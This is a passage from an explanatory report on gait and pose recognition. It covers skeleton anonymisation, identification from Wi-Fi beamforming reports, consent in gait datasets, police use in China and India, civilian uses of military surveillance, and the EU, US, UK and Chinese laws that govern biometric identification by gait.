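MIRAGE uses the current and earlier frames to decide how to move each joint, and it moves them by 21 centimetres on average. It appears to work very well against a recogniser that was not trained on its output, but the strongest retrained attacker still succeeded 49.3% of the time. Carr and colleagues say that MIRAGE reduces identity leakage but does not anonymise.

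The method in the last row of the table uses motion retargeting. *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization* (2024) describes a version that separates a movement from the body that performed it and puts the movement on a dummy. This hides limb lengths, a strong clue to identity, but it also destroys much of the information that made the skeletons useful. Hospitals would face the same trade-off between privacy and usefulness. *GaitProtector* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely checked whether a disguised walk keeps the details that doctors need.

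Some people are also much easier to identify than the average suggests. One recogniser that had never trained on MIRAGE's output identified the person in 9.5% of clips overall, but in 43.9% of one person's clips. For seven of the twelve recognisers that Carr and colleagues tested, the same two people were the easiest to identify.

Storing skeletons instead of video is still worthwhile, because a leak would not show faces or clothes. But it offers little protection from an operator who wants to identify people, since the operator can run the same pose software on footage of known people and compare the results. Skeletons should have the same safeguards as video.

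### Identifying people from Wi-Fi signals

Unlike cameras, Wi-Fi can detect people through walls, because a person walking through the signal changes it. Since Wi-Fi 5, many routers have aimed their signal at each device, a technique called beamforming. To let the router aim, phones and laptops regularly send it a compressed report of how its signal reached them. These reports are unencrypted, so anyone in range with an ordinary Wi-Fi card can record them without the network's password. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lend Me Your Beam*, used such reports to detect whether a room was occupied.

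Todt and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, used them to identify people. In November 2024 they asked 197 volunteers to walk through a room with Wi-Fi antennas in four positions, one of them in the neighbouring room and out of line with the walk. The volunteers walked normally, fast, with a backpack, with a crate of bottles and through a turnstile. Because of technical faults, only 161 people had usable reports. Each normal walk produced about 40 reports over roughly four seconds, and each report contained 740 numbers.

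Researchers trained a fairly simple network on 80% of the normal walks and tested it on the rest, where it named the right person 99.5% of the time. It remained reliable for the other walking styles without retraining, and reducing the number of reports hardly affected it. To check whether the network had learned something about the session instead of the person, they tested it on recordings of the empty room made between volunteers. It linked these to the volunteer before or after about 2% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing.

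The 99.5% figure is striking, but it comes from a narrow test. Everyone in the test was also in the training data, so it did not measure whether the network could tell that someone was a stranger. Each volunteer came for up to an hour, probably in the same clothes throughout, and could not wear baggy clothes, skirts or heels. Most importantly, a network trained on one antenna position usually identified the right person less than 5% of the time from the others, though accuracy was just over 25% in one direction between two neighbouring positions. A café's Wi-Fi might therefore recognise a returning customer, but the same model would be nearly useless in the shop next door. In its present form, the method threatens people's anonymity at particular places more than it allows anyone to follow them across a city.

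Crowds are another difficulty. In *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification*, Custance, Khan and Parkinson (2026) tested ten people with the ESP32, a cheap Wi-Fi chip, mostly with two or five of them walking at once. They tried six ways of separating the mixed signals, and accuracy ranged from 39% to 56%. They conclude that the sensors limit accuracy more than the algorithms do. Their chips recorded rawer signal measurements than the beamforming reports, so the result does not contradict Todt and colleagues. It suggests that identifying people on a busy street is much harder than identifying one person in a quiet room.

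Most defences are still proposals. Encrypting the reports would require a change to the Wi-Fi standard and might make devices incompatible. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) proposes a report with a mathematical privacy guarantee that still lets the router aim its signal. The Karlsruhe researchers called for safeguards in IEEE 802.11bf, a standard for sensing people and objects with Wi-Fi, according to their institute's press office (KIT, 2025).

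### Masks, protests and chilling effects

Protesters who fear retaliation often cover their faces and leave their phones at home. Gait recognition makes covering the face less effective, and the Wi-Fi method could identify people who aren't carrying a phone. Todt and colleagues describe a scenario in which an oppressive state records people passing a coffee shop on their way to a protest. On ordinary days, the state uses their phones to link each signal pattern to a person. On the day of the protest they leave their phones behind, but their walk still identifies them, and the militia can wait for them the next time they pass.

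In *Masking protest* (2026), Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, presents masks and AI surveillance as an identification problem for police worldwide. Police have a legitimate interest in finding the few protesters who commit violence while masked, but the same software can also identify the peaceful majority. It would also make mask bans, such as the one Hong Kong imposed during its 2019 protests, less useful to police, because a mask hides less when they can recognise a person's walk. For the same reason, protesters who are allowed to wear masks are less safe than they think.

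To identify a masked marcher by her walk, police need a recording of it linked to her name. That recording could come from an earlier march, a police station's cameras or a checkpoint. Police might not need one if a camera caught her putting on the mask. Crowded streets would make recognition harder, and none of the FarSight results come from a packed march.

Surveillance can also keep people from marching. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up something lawful because they fear the consequences of being watched. In a survey that the London Policing Ethics Panel published in 2019, younger people were more likely than older ones to say that they would stay away from events where police used live face recognition. People may not do what they tell a survey they would. Jonathon Penney's 2016 study measured behaviour, using traffic to Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects such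 as terrorism. Views fell abruptly after the June 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Other news could explain part of the fall, and reading an article at home is a much smaller step than joining a march.

Neither study concerned gait, but both suggest that deterrence depends on what people believe about surveillance. An inaccurate system could therefore keep people at home as effectively as an accurate one, if they had heard of it and thought it worked. Secret surveillance deters nobody, but people cannot protect themselves from it. Todt and colleagues call this an "inverse panopticon". In a panopticon, a type of prison, inmates behave well because a guard might be watching at any moment, whereas people walking past the café's router behave as though nobody is watching.

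## How the technology moves from military to civilian use

A state that used a café's router to identify protesters would be engaging in function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes other than the one that justified it. People often confuse this with dual use, which means that a technology has both military and civilian uses. Satellite navigation is dual-use because the same signal guides a missile and a delivery van. Eurodac, the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, is a case of function creep that involved no army and no change in how fingerprinting works. It opened in 2003 to help governments work out which country should handle an asylum claim, and since 2015 police have been able to search it when investigating serious crimes.

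BRIAR was dual-use from the start, since IARPA's list of missions included border security and transport facilities as well as the protection of military forces. A border agency that adopted the software would be using it as planned, so that would not be function creep. A city police force that used it to identify marchers would be harder to defend, though "critical infrastructure", which is also on the list, could cover much of a city centre. Function creep is therefore a limited complaint, because a government can avoid it by listing broad purposes at the outset without giving the people it films any more protection.

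### Routes out of a military programme

*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, which anyone can read, describes FarSight's design and names law enforcement, border security, wide-area surveillance and "public media analytics" as applications. The code for BigGait, FarSight's gait component, has been free to download with a trained model since May 2024 from *OpenGait*, Shiqi Yu Group's collection of gait recognition software. A note there limits the code to academic purposes and rules out commercial use. The restriction may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it would probably not stop a police force abroad, and a company could write its own version from the published description.

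The training footage is harder to get. In *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) complain that restrictions on BRIAR's data shut out many academic, foreign and commercial users. A rival can copy FarSight's method but can't get the footage of most of the 3,194 people it was trained on.

Contractors also carry what they learn from one customer to the next. Accenture Federal Services led one of BRIAR's original teams. Its parent company, Accenture, led the group that the Department of Homeland Security chose in 2004 to build US-VISIT, which records foreign visitors' fingerprints and photographs at the border. Accenture's team had left BRIAR by June 2025, and nothing suggests that it has sold gait recognition to a border agency. But a civilian agency that wanted the technology would already know a contractor that had worked on it.

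Equipment can move directly to civilian agencies, as surplus or on loan. The Pentagon has passed surplus gear to American police since the 1990s under the 1033 programme. In May 2020 US Customs and Border Protection flew a Predator drone, a larger model than the one the CIA used at Zhawar Kili, over protests in Minneapolis. The agency had bought its Predators to patrol the borders, so this was function creep. The drone is not known to have carried recognition software, but an agency with such software could run it later on the recorded video.

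Discarded military devices can still hold biometric records when civilians buy them. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that a German security researcher had bought a US military fingerprint and iris scanner on eBay for $68. It held records of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq. Gait signatures would be as easy to lose, since at FarSight's 43 kilobytes per person, records for that many people would take up about 113 megabytes.

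### Chinese footage in an American system

FarSight's developers trained its gait and body-shape models on BRIAR's volunteers and on two Chinese academic collections, CCPG and CCGR, which cover conditions that were scarce in BRIAR. BRIAR required each volunteer to appear in at least two sets of clothes. For CCPG, Li, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Exploration of Person Re-identification and Gait Recognition*, filmed 200 volunteers in seven outfits each, using ten cameras in and around a disused factory building. They also made a version with greyed-out faces to imitate masks. For CCGR, Zou, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Covariate Gait Recognition*, had 970 people walk 54 times each in view of 33 cameras, including one directly overhead, an angle that makes recognition from drones difficult.

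Several of the people who made CCPG worked for Watrix, the gait recognition company. One was Yongzhen Huang, whom the Associated Press identified as its chief executive in 2018. He also co-wrote *OpenGait* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a gait network called GaitBase. FarSight uses an improved GaitBase to turn BigGait's output into a signature. Dingqiang Ye, the student who led the work on BigGait, was a visiting scholar at Michigan State while taking a master's degree at a university in Shenzhen. US intelligence therefore paid for a system that owes part of its training and design to people at a company whose software Chinese police use.

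Some American critics worry instead about help going to China. Fox News reported a claim by the firm Strategy Risks that American funding had helped Chinese laboratories develop gait recognition, and that this facilitated mass surveillance. The laboratories have ties to CETC, a Chinese state defence conglomerate. FarSight's history is not evidence for or against that claim, but it does show that both countries have benefited from open research. "Military technology" is also a poor description of gait recognition, because armies and police forces are drawing on the same academic work, often by the same people.

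### What the people filmed agreed to

The people in CCPG and CCGR were volunteers. For CCPG, Li and colleagues had permission for research purposes from the authorities and the 200 adult participants, and promised to protect the participants' privacy. CCGR's participants, aged 6 to 70, gave written consent. According to the dataset's download page, *Cross-Covariate Gait Recognition*, they signed the protocol, added a fingerprint and were paid for the copyright in the data.

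It is unclear whether the participants agreed to help US intelligence. CCGR's terms allow only academic, non-commercial research, and universities built FarSight, so the wording probably permits it. But IARPA funded the work for surveillance, and someone who had agreed to "research" might not have expected that. FarSight's developers call the two collections "public domain datasets". The makers of both set conditions, so the developers presumably mean that anyone can obtain them. CCGR's terms forbid users to pass the footage on but do not mention networks trained on it.

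A participant in CCGR might object to helping build surveillance software even if it never harmed them, just as some people would refuse to work in an arms factory even if the job were safe. FarSight has harmed nobody in CCGR, because the network learned only what distinguishes one walk from another and the participants are not in its gallery. That is a good defense if consent exists only to protect participants from harm to themselves. But a participant who objected to the software's purpose needed to know who would use the footage, and nobody could have guaranteed that once the dataset was public.

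BRIAR's own volunteers presumably knew more about what they were joining. Those pictured in *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender* (2025) had given informed consent to take part and to appear in publications. Their files are also more revealing, with annotations that include date of birth, gender and weight, according to *Whole-body Detection, Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range*.

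In March 2014, researchers at Duke University in North Carolina filmed about 2,000 students without their consent for a collection called DukeMTMC, using eight cameras set up to catch the crowds between lectures. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) reports that the students might not have known, and that academics, security contractors and military researchers around the world downloaded the footage. *Duke MTMC*, an analysis of more than 100 papers that used the collection, found over twice as many citations from China as from the United States, some of them in papers linked to the Chinese military.

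According to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), DukeMTMC was taken down in June 2019 after a Financial Times report, but copies and derivatives remained available. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites a study by Peng and colleagues that found hundreds of papers still using DukeMTMC and another withdrawn dataset months later. Li and colleagues' 2023 paper on CCPG still includes two DukeMTMC derivatives in its list of comparable datasets, though it gives only their statistics.

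Because withdrawal works so badly, the conditions of release matter more. Anyone can download CCGR without making a request, so its makers cannot know who has it. *MMGait* (2026), a newer collection, requires applicants to state their institution and purpose, and its participants agreed specifically to release to qualified researchers. Its makers keep no list connecting participants to their names, which protects participants if the data leak. It also means that if a woman changed her mind and asked for her recordings to be removed, somebody would have to film her walking and search the collection for her.

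Consent is hardest to get for the most realistic footage. *GaitSnippet* (2025) reports that researchers filmed the Gait3D collection in a supermarket and the GREW collection with many cameras over a single day. Zou and colleagues count 4,000 people in Gait3D and 26,345 in GREW. Asking that many passers-by would be slow, and people who know about the cameras may not walk as they usually do. *BarbieGait* (Cai, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which again involves Watrix, offers a way around this with a collection of synthetic people in varied clothes. Synthetic people don't have to consent, but if the method works, developers could build surveillance software without the help of anyone who might have refused.

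### Police use in China and India

Watrix is the best-documented supplier of gait recognition to police. Police in Beijing and Shanghai were using its software by November 2018, when Huang told the Associated Press that it could identify people from up to 50 metres away, even from behind or with their faces covered. He put its accuracy at 94%, which means little without a gallery size and a false positive rate. The software could not yet work on live video. Users uploaded a recording, and searching an hour of footage took about ten minutes. At that speed, one computer would need about 13 days to search a single day's video from 80 cameras, so in 2018 the software could help detectives search recordings but could not have raised alerts in a crowd.

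*MPANet*, a paper that Watrix staff wrote with the Beijing Institute of Technology, lists crime investigation and video surveillance among the uses of gait recognition. This is evidence of the company's aims, but it does not show how often police use the software now or how often it is wrong. No error rates from police work have been found.

In October 2026, police in the Indian city of Nagpur said gait analysis had helped them identify and arrest a 35-year-old man. He is accused, but has not been convicted, of entering an 82-year-old woman's home on the evening of 16 October and beating her with a wooden rod. *Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports that officers examined footage from more than 80 cameras and that the gait analysis was "aided by AI tools and technical data". Police said the man often changed his clothes to avoid recognition, and they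 linked him to five other cases.

The newspaper names no software and does not specify whether software or officers made the match. "Gait analysis" could describe any of three procedures:

| What the police may have done | How reliable it is likely to be |
|---|---|
| Software compared the attacker's walk with a gallery of known offenders | FarSight ranks the right person in its top 20 in 91% of searches when faces are unusable, provided that he is on file. If he is not, all 20 names are wrong. |
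| Software followed an unnamed figure from camera to camera until he showed his face or reached an address | FarSight accepts 65% of genuine pairs and 0.1% of false ones, and a mistake at one camera carries over to the next. |
| Officers watched the clips and decided that the walks looked alike | In the point-light experiment, viewers picked the right friend out of six 38% of the time. Nobody has tested these officers. |

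The difference matters to the accused man because his lawyer could ask for a program's error rate, but an officer's impression has none. Officers who already suspected him would also have been more likely to find his walk familiar. The "technical data" may have been the main evidence identifying him, if they were phone records, for instance. Newspapers report the arrests that gait analysis led to, not the searches where it didn't help, so one success is weak evidence that the method works.

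There is no firm evidence that police or border agencies in the United States, Europe or the Gulf states use gait-matching software. Identifi does not use gait, English courts have heard gait evidence from podiatrists, and Blaze News retracted its pipe-bomb story. In Switzerland, Komaty and colleagues are studying gait for border control, but their subjects are 70 consenting volunteers. Some agencies may be using software they have not disclosed.

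### Missing people, masked attackers and disasters

*Unconstrained Body Recognition at Altitude and Range* acknowledges that research on identifying bodies carries risks for individuals and societies, and gives finding missing people, including children, as one of its benefits. This is the best case for civilian use. Suppose that an old man with dementia has wandered off in a city, and his daughter has a phone video of him walking. Police compare his signature with 20,000 clips from the city's cameras. At FarSight's one-to-one rates for unusable faces, they get about 20 clips of strangers. If three of the clips show him and the comparisons are independent, the chance of finding at least one is

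1 − 0.35³ = 96%

An officer and the missing man's daughter can look through the results in a few minutes, and she can recognize him by sight. If a match is wrong, somebody makes a wasted trip. The same search would be alarming if police were looking for a protester, but here the man's family has asked for it, and he would probably want to be found.

The estimate is optimistic, because recognisers do worse when the two recordings come from very different cameras, such as a phone and a street camera. On the first day, when finding him is most urgent, a description of his clothes might work as well. An old video would help little in finding a child who has been missing for years, because children's bodies and walks change as they grow. To find one man, the software has to compute a signature for everybody who passed. Police could limit that by searching only the relevant hours and then deleting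 the signatures.

The Nagpur attack is a harder case because the suspect took care not to be recognised. A shortlist of possible matches from a police gallery may lead detectives to evidence that does not depend on resemblance, such as a fingerprint or stolen goods. But these galleries contain people whom police have recorded before, so whenever the attacker is not on file, the same people would come under suspicion again. Following the attacker from camera to camera needs no gallery, so it avoids this problem, and detectives can check each match between cameras before relying on it.

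Gait recognition offers much less after an earthquake or a flood. Rescuers with a drone need to know that someone is on a roof but not who it is, and a person who is trapped or badly hurt is not walking. BRIAR's teams had to build software that detects people through haze and from steep angles. That software would be valuable to rescuers, but it works without signatures or a gallery. Faces, fingerprints and DNA are better than gait for reuniting families and identifying the dead afterwards.

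Border control is the civilian use closest to BRIAR's aims, and a better lens may be enough there to recognise faces at a distance. Komaty and colleagues had volunteers register their faces by phone, then stop and face a camera 100 metres away. With a zoom lens and three registration pictures, the best face recogniser wrongly rejected 0.7% of genuine matches at a threshold meant to accept 0.1% of false ones. Without the zoom, the average face was 18 by 22 pixels, and the best recogniser had an equal error rate of 36.7% with a camera on the third floor. The equal error rate is the error rate when a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share, and guessing would give 50%.

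Gait recognition would help identify travellers who do not stop and look up at a camera. But Komaty and colleagues consider it unfeasible in practice for people to register their walk remotely, so they build their reference gallery from ordinary surveillance footage. A border agency that did the same would have to record travellers' walks with its own cameras, and a traveller who had agreed to register her face might not realise that her walk was being recorded too.

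### Battlefield tools and residents

Many people object to police using any military tool on residents, however useful it may be. In the case of long-range recognition, they argue that armies want the technology for places where people do not cooperate and some are armed, and that the danger there excuses secret recording and frequent mistakes. In their view, police at home do not have that excuse, because they need a reason to single somebody out. The secrecy and mistakes are built into the tool, so police who adopt it would also record people secretly and make frequent mistakes.

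A technology's military origin does not by itself show that its civilian use is harmful. The Pentagon developed GPS, which ambulances use, and FarSight is only partly military in origin.

The claim about danger is the central issue. The shepherd below the watchtower is also a resident, of a country where a foreign army has built the tower. If it is wrong to put city dwellers on file without their knowledge, critics need to explain why it is acceptable to do it to him. They could answer that soldiers' lives are at stake, but so was the life of the woman in Nagpur. It is more consistent to hold that a specific danger can justify a search in either place, but that general danger does not justify scanning everybody.

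Police investigating an attack are responding to a specific danger, with a known crime, place and time, but police scanning a railway station are not. Their results would also be worse than the army's, because cities have bigger crowds and a smaller share of wanted people. With the same ten wanted people as in the watchtower example, but 100,000 passers-by instead of 10,000, FarSight would raise about 1,000 wrong alerts instead of 100, and still only 3 right ones. Station scanning also differs from airport searches, which its defenders can cite as a precedent for searching everybody without suspicion. Airport passengers can see the scanner and know why it is there, and it does not let anyone recognise them in another city a week later.

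Police can remove some of the military features by raising the threshold, keeping the gallery small and deleting footage quickly. But people would still not notice a camera filming them from hundreds of metres away, so they would have to learn of it from signs or from a letter sent after the search.

The argument therefore supports a ban on scanning crowds, but not a ban on using the tool to look for a missing man with dementia. It also no longer depends on where the tool came from, so the same limits would make sense for Watrix's software, which police were using three years before BRIAR began.

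### Whether suppliers can set limits

Developers can try to forbid certain uses of their technology by contract, but a government may penalize them for seeking such limits. The AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

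Suppliers of gait software have even less control. Anyone who has downloaded OpenGait's code and a trained model can run them without contacting the developers, who would probably never find out. Keeping the model private gives the developers more control, but not over customers who have paid for it. The government has unlimited rights to the footage that BRIAR's research teams collected, so the universities have little say over which agency uses it next.

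## Which laws cover identification by gait and pose

Suppliers have little control over recognition software once they have sold it, so most limits on its use have to come from law. A law protects a person under military surveillance only if its definitions include gait, it applies to whoever runs the camera, and it does not exempt armies. Hardly any law meets all three conditions.

| Law | Does it cover gait? | Whom it binds | Armed forces |
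|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, a recital names it | Suppliers and users of AI systems, including police | Exempt when the purpose is military, defence or national security |
| EU data protection law | Yes, as a behavioural characteristic | Companies and public bodies, with separate rules for police | National security is exempt |
| Illinois biometric law | No | Private companies | Does not bind government |
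| California privacy law | Yes, by name | Larger businesses | Does not bind government |
| US Fourth Amendment | Has no list of traits | Every level of US government | Binds them at home, but protects few foreigners abroad |
| UK Data Protection Act | Yes, as a behavioural characteristic | Companies, police and intelligence agencies | Can claim exemptions for defence and national security |
| China's personal information law | Probably, as "biometrics" | Companies and state bodies | Not exempt in the text, but military data have separate rules |
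| Law of war | Applies to any way of choosing a target | Parties to an armed conflict | The main subject |

### The European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A walk is behavioural and build is physical, so both fit. The EU AI Act's *Recital 15* removes any doubt by listing body shape, gait and posture among the features that can identify people. (A recital is an introductory passage that helps courts interpret an EU law.)

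The Act exempts verification, but it uses the word more narrowly than biometrics specialists do. The exemption covers systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a door that opens for staff. The lorry driver has not claimed an identity, so an analyst who compares two recordings of him one-to-one probably can't rely on the exemption.

The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, the Act's term for identifying people, typically at a distance and without their taking part, by comparing them with a reference database. Since February 2025 the Act has barred police from doing this in real time in places open to the public, with three exceptions:

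- searching for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in crimes from a fixed list, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, and nobody may make a decision that harms a person's legal position based only on its output.

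The Act treats searches of stored footage more leniently. It classes them as high-risk, so they are legal but come with duties. A police force looking for a particular suspect must ask for authorisation within 48 hours, unless it is using the software to identify a suspect for the first time. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. Both would see the same lookalike and tend to make the same mistake, so the second check would catch fewer errors than if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, if each reviewer wrongly confirmed one false match in ten, only one in a hundred would get past both. National or EU law can waive the two-person rule for police and border agencies.

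These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date for biometric systems as 2 December 2027. The regulation did not postpone the ban on live identification. For now, the AI Act therefore restricts police much more when they scan a crowd live than when they record it and search the video the next day, which is the task that FarSight does better.

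The Act may also not cover re-identification. Software that follows an unnamed person from camera to camera compares him with other unnamed people, who may not count as a "reference database", and it doesn't need to establish who he is.

Data protection law is clearer on this point. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies and most public bodies from processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A signature that a network computes from ordinary street video counts as biometric data, although the video itself does not. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, count recognising the same unnamed person on a later visit as unique identification. On that reading, Person 17 has the same protection as someone whose name is on file.

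A separate directive lets police process biometric data only where strictly necessary, and the EU's Court of Justice has enforced this standard. In January 2023 the court ruled that Bulgarian police could not systematically collect biometric and genetic data from everyone charged with an intentional offence. The same reasoning would count against a police force that recorded the walk of everyone passing through its stations.

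### When a military system changes hands in Europe

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that public or private bodies use for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, so a private company guarding an army base could qualify, but an army unit helping police to find burglars could not.

Gait software built for an army loses the exemption if a police force takes it over, even temporarily, and the force must then make sure that it complies with the Act. A supplier that sells one product for both military and civilian purposes must comply from the start. BRIAR's missions include both force protection and transport security, so software sold in Europe for all of them would fall under the Act. An army that buys a police system and uses it for defence does not have to follow the Act.

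The weak point is national security, a term that governments can stretch. EU data protection law also excludes it, but the exclusion has limits, according to the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog. In 2020, in a case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net, the Court of Justice held that EU law still applies when a government orders telecoms companies to keep data for national security. EU law might therefore apply to an intelligence agency that ordered shopping centres to run gait recognition, but probably not to one that used its own cameras.

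### State laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on biometric data. The best-known state law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get written permission before collecting a biometric identifier and lets people sue violators for $1,000 or $5,000. The act counts only retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry as biometric identifiers.

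Gait isn't on the list, so whether the law covers a system depends on its other components. FarSight also computes a signature of the face, which probably counts as a scan of face geometry. The law would not cover a company that sold only the gait module. A plaintiff might argue that pose estimators also scan the face, because they locate the nose, eyes and ears. A court might reject that argument because five points on a distant head can't identify anyone.

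The California Consumer Privacy Act defines biometric information broadly, covering any characteristic used to establish identity, and its examples include "gait patterns or rhythms". It applies to for-profit businesses above a certain size. Californians can ask such a business what information it holds on them, have much of it deleted, and limit how the business uses it, but the business doesn't need permission before filming. The Act does not cover publicly available information, but a recording of someone walking down a street does not count as public if it captures biometric information without their knowledge, as most long-range recording does.

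Neither law binds the police or the army. Against the government, Americans have to rely mainly on the Constitution.

### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant for one. To decide whether something is a search, courts generally ask whether the government has intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), the Supreme Court held that people cannot reasonably expect the sound of their voice or the look of their face to be secret. A person's walk is at least as public as their voice, so the government could argue that measuring gait is not a search.

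*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) is the best answer to that argument. Without a warrant, the FBI had obtained 127 days of records showing which mobile phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to, which gave 12,898 locations. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was a search, because such a long record gives an intimate picture of a person's life even though each location was exposed to others. The majority also held that courts must take account of more sophisticated systems already in use or in development. Gait software improves quickly, so a defendant could use that passage against the argument that today's links are too unreliable to matter.

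However, the majority limited its ruling. It said it was not calling into question conventional tools such as security cameras, or considering collection for foreign affairs or national security. A camera network that recognises people is arguably no longer conventional, but the Court has not decided this for gait recognition.

The Baltimore case is closer to drone surveillance. In 2020 the city's police hired a company to fly planes overhead for at least 40 hours a week. Their cameras photographed about 90% of Baltimore every second, and the company kept the images for 45 days. Each person appeared as a dot, too small to show a face or gait. A trial judge refused to stop the programme, partly because the tracks of people's movements were interrupted whenever the planes landed for the night.

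In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled by eight votes to seven that police could often identify a dot in the aerial footage, for instance from the house it left in the morning, and that looking into this record of everyone's movements was a search that needed a warrant. Gait recognition would strengthen the case against such a programme, since it could link a person's movements from one day to the next if the cameras were sharp enough to show how people walk.

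The ruling binds federal courts in only five states. In the same year, another federal appeals court, whose area includes Chicago, reached a different result in *United States v. Tuggle*. It held that police did not conduct a search when they filmed the outside of a man's home for about 18 months with cameras on poles. A network of street cameras with gait software uses fixed cameras, as in *Tuggle*, but follows people across a city, as the Baltimore system did, so lawyers could argue either way about whether using it is a search.

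The Fourth Amendment binds the armed forces, but it gives little protection to foreigners they watch abroad. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not apply when US agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico.

### Military help to American police

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps or Space Force to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. For example, a soldier may not arrest a burglar whom a military drone has recognised. But the ban does not cover the National Guard when state governors command it, and the Insurrection Act allows presidents to use troops against serious unrest.

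Congress has also authorised several kinds of indirect help. The armed forces may pass on information collected in normal training and operations, lend equipment, and provide people to operate it, including for aerial reconnaissance in some types of case. The law restricts soldiers' actions towards people much more than it restricts the information the military can hold about them. A military unit could, for example, lawfully film a border crossing for a civilian agency and hand over the video, which the agency could search with its own software.

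### The United Kingdom

The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 uses nearly the same definition of biometric data as the GDPR. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) quotes the definition and gives as an example technology that identifies people by "the way they walk". When police use such data to identify someone, the processing must be strictly necessary.

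The consultation calls the current law a patchwork. A resident of Croydon, where police have used live face recognition, would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and several local policies to understand the legal basis for that use. Gait adds to the confusion because the definition used for police biometrics in England and Wales covers only DNA and fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner lays out blueprint for regulating police use of biometrics*.

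The *Bridges* ruling (2020) would probably stop a police force from using gait software today. In that case, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to put the cameras, and the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. A force that adopted gait software would have to run those checks itself, because it would have no published error rates to rely on.

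The government plans a new law on biometrics, facial recognition and "similar technologies" that would bind police and other public bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), issued the same day, adds independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. It also promises that police will use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present. If the final law applies that rule only to faces, police could scan the gaits of people in a crowd without meeting it.

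Privacy International (2026), a campaign group, complained that the consultation failed to mention gait analysis. The consultation does give "the way they walk" as an example, but the group was right that gait was missing from the table of technologies the framework might cover. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2026) devoted most of his response to whether the law should cover emerging technologies relevant to national security. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, called it essential that Parliament be able to add technologies later. He also listed unanswered questions, including how officials will measure necessity and proportionality. The government intends to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet introduced when he wrote.

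The plan is also limited because the consultation left out covert surveillance, which comes under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. Surveillance is covert under that Act if police carry it out in a way calculated to keep people unaware of it. A long-range camera on a visible mast may be overt in law even if nobody below notices it. If police hid the same camera to follow a suspect, they would need an authorisation under the Act. The armed forces can also grant authorisations for covert surveillance.

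Scotland has a better definition of biometric data, in the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020. It covers behavioural characteristics, which include gait, and ministers can update it. The commissioner, Brian Plastow, oversees how police handle biometric data but not public cameras in general. In September 2026 he called for a new strategy on surveillance in public spaces (Liang, 2026, *Scotland's biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy*). The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *From ambivalence to assurance* argues that the existing strategy, from 2011, predates modern video analysis, and that Scotland lacks both a surveillance camera commissioner and a code of practice.

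Plastow wants Police Scotland to have live face recognition, and points out that Scottish supermarkets already use it on shoppers. By the end of the month he had renewed his call for legislation to govern it, according to *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation* (O'Sullivan, 2026). A strategy focused on faces would leave the legal position of gait recognition unchanged.

### China

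China's rules on face recognition took effect in June 2025. They require organisations to have a specific purpose and a real need for the technology, and to offer another way to check identity if one would serve the same purpose. Cameras that recognise faces in public places must be necessary for public security and have clear signs. But the rules cover only facial information, so they do not apply to Watrix's software when it identifies people by gait alone.

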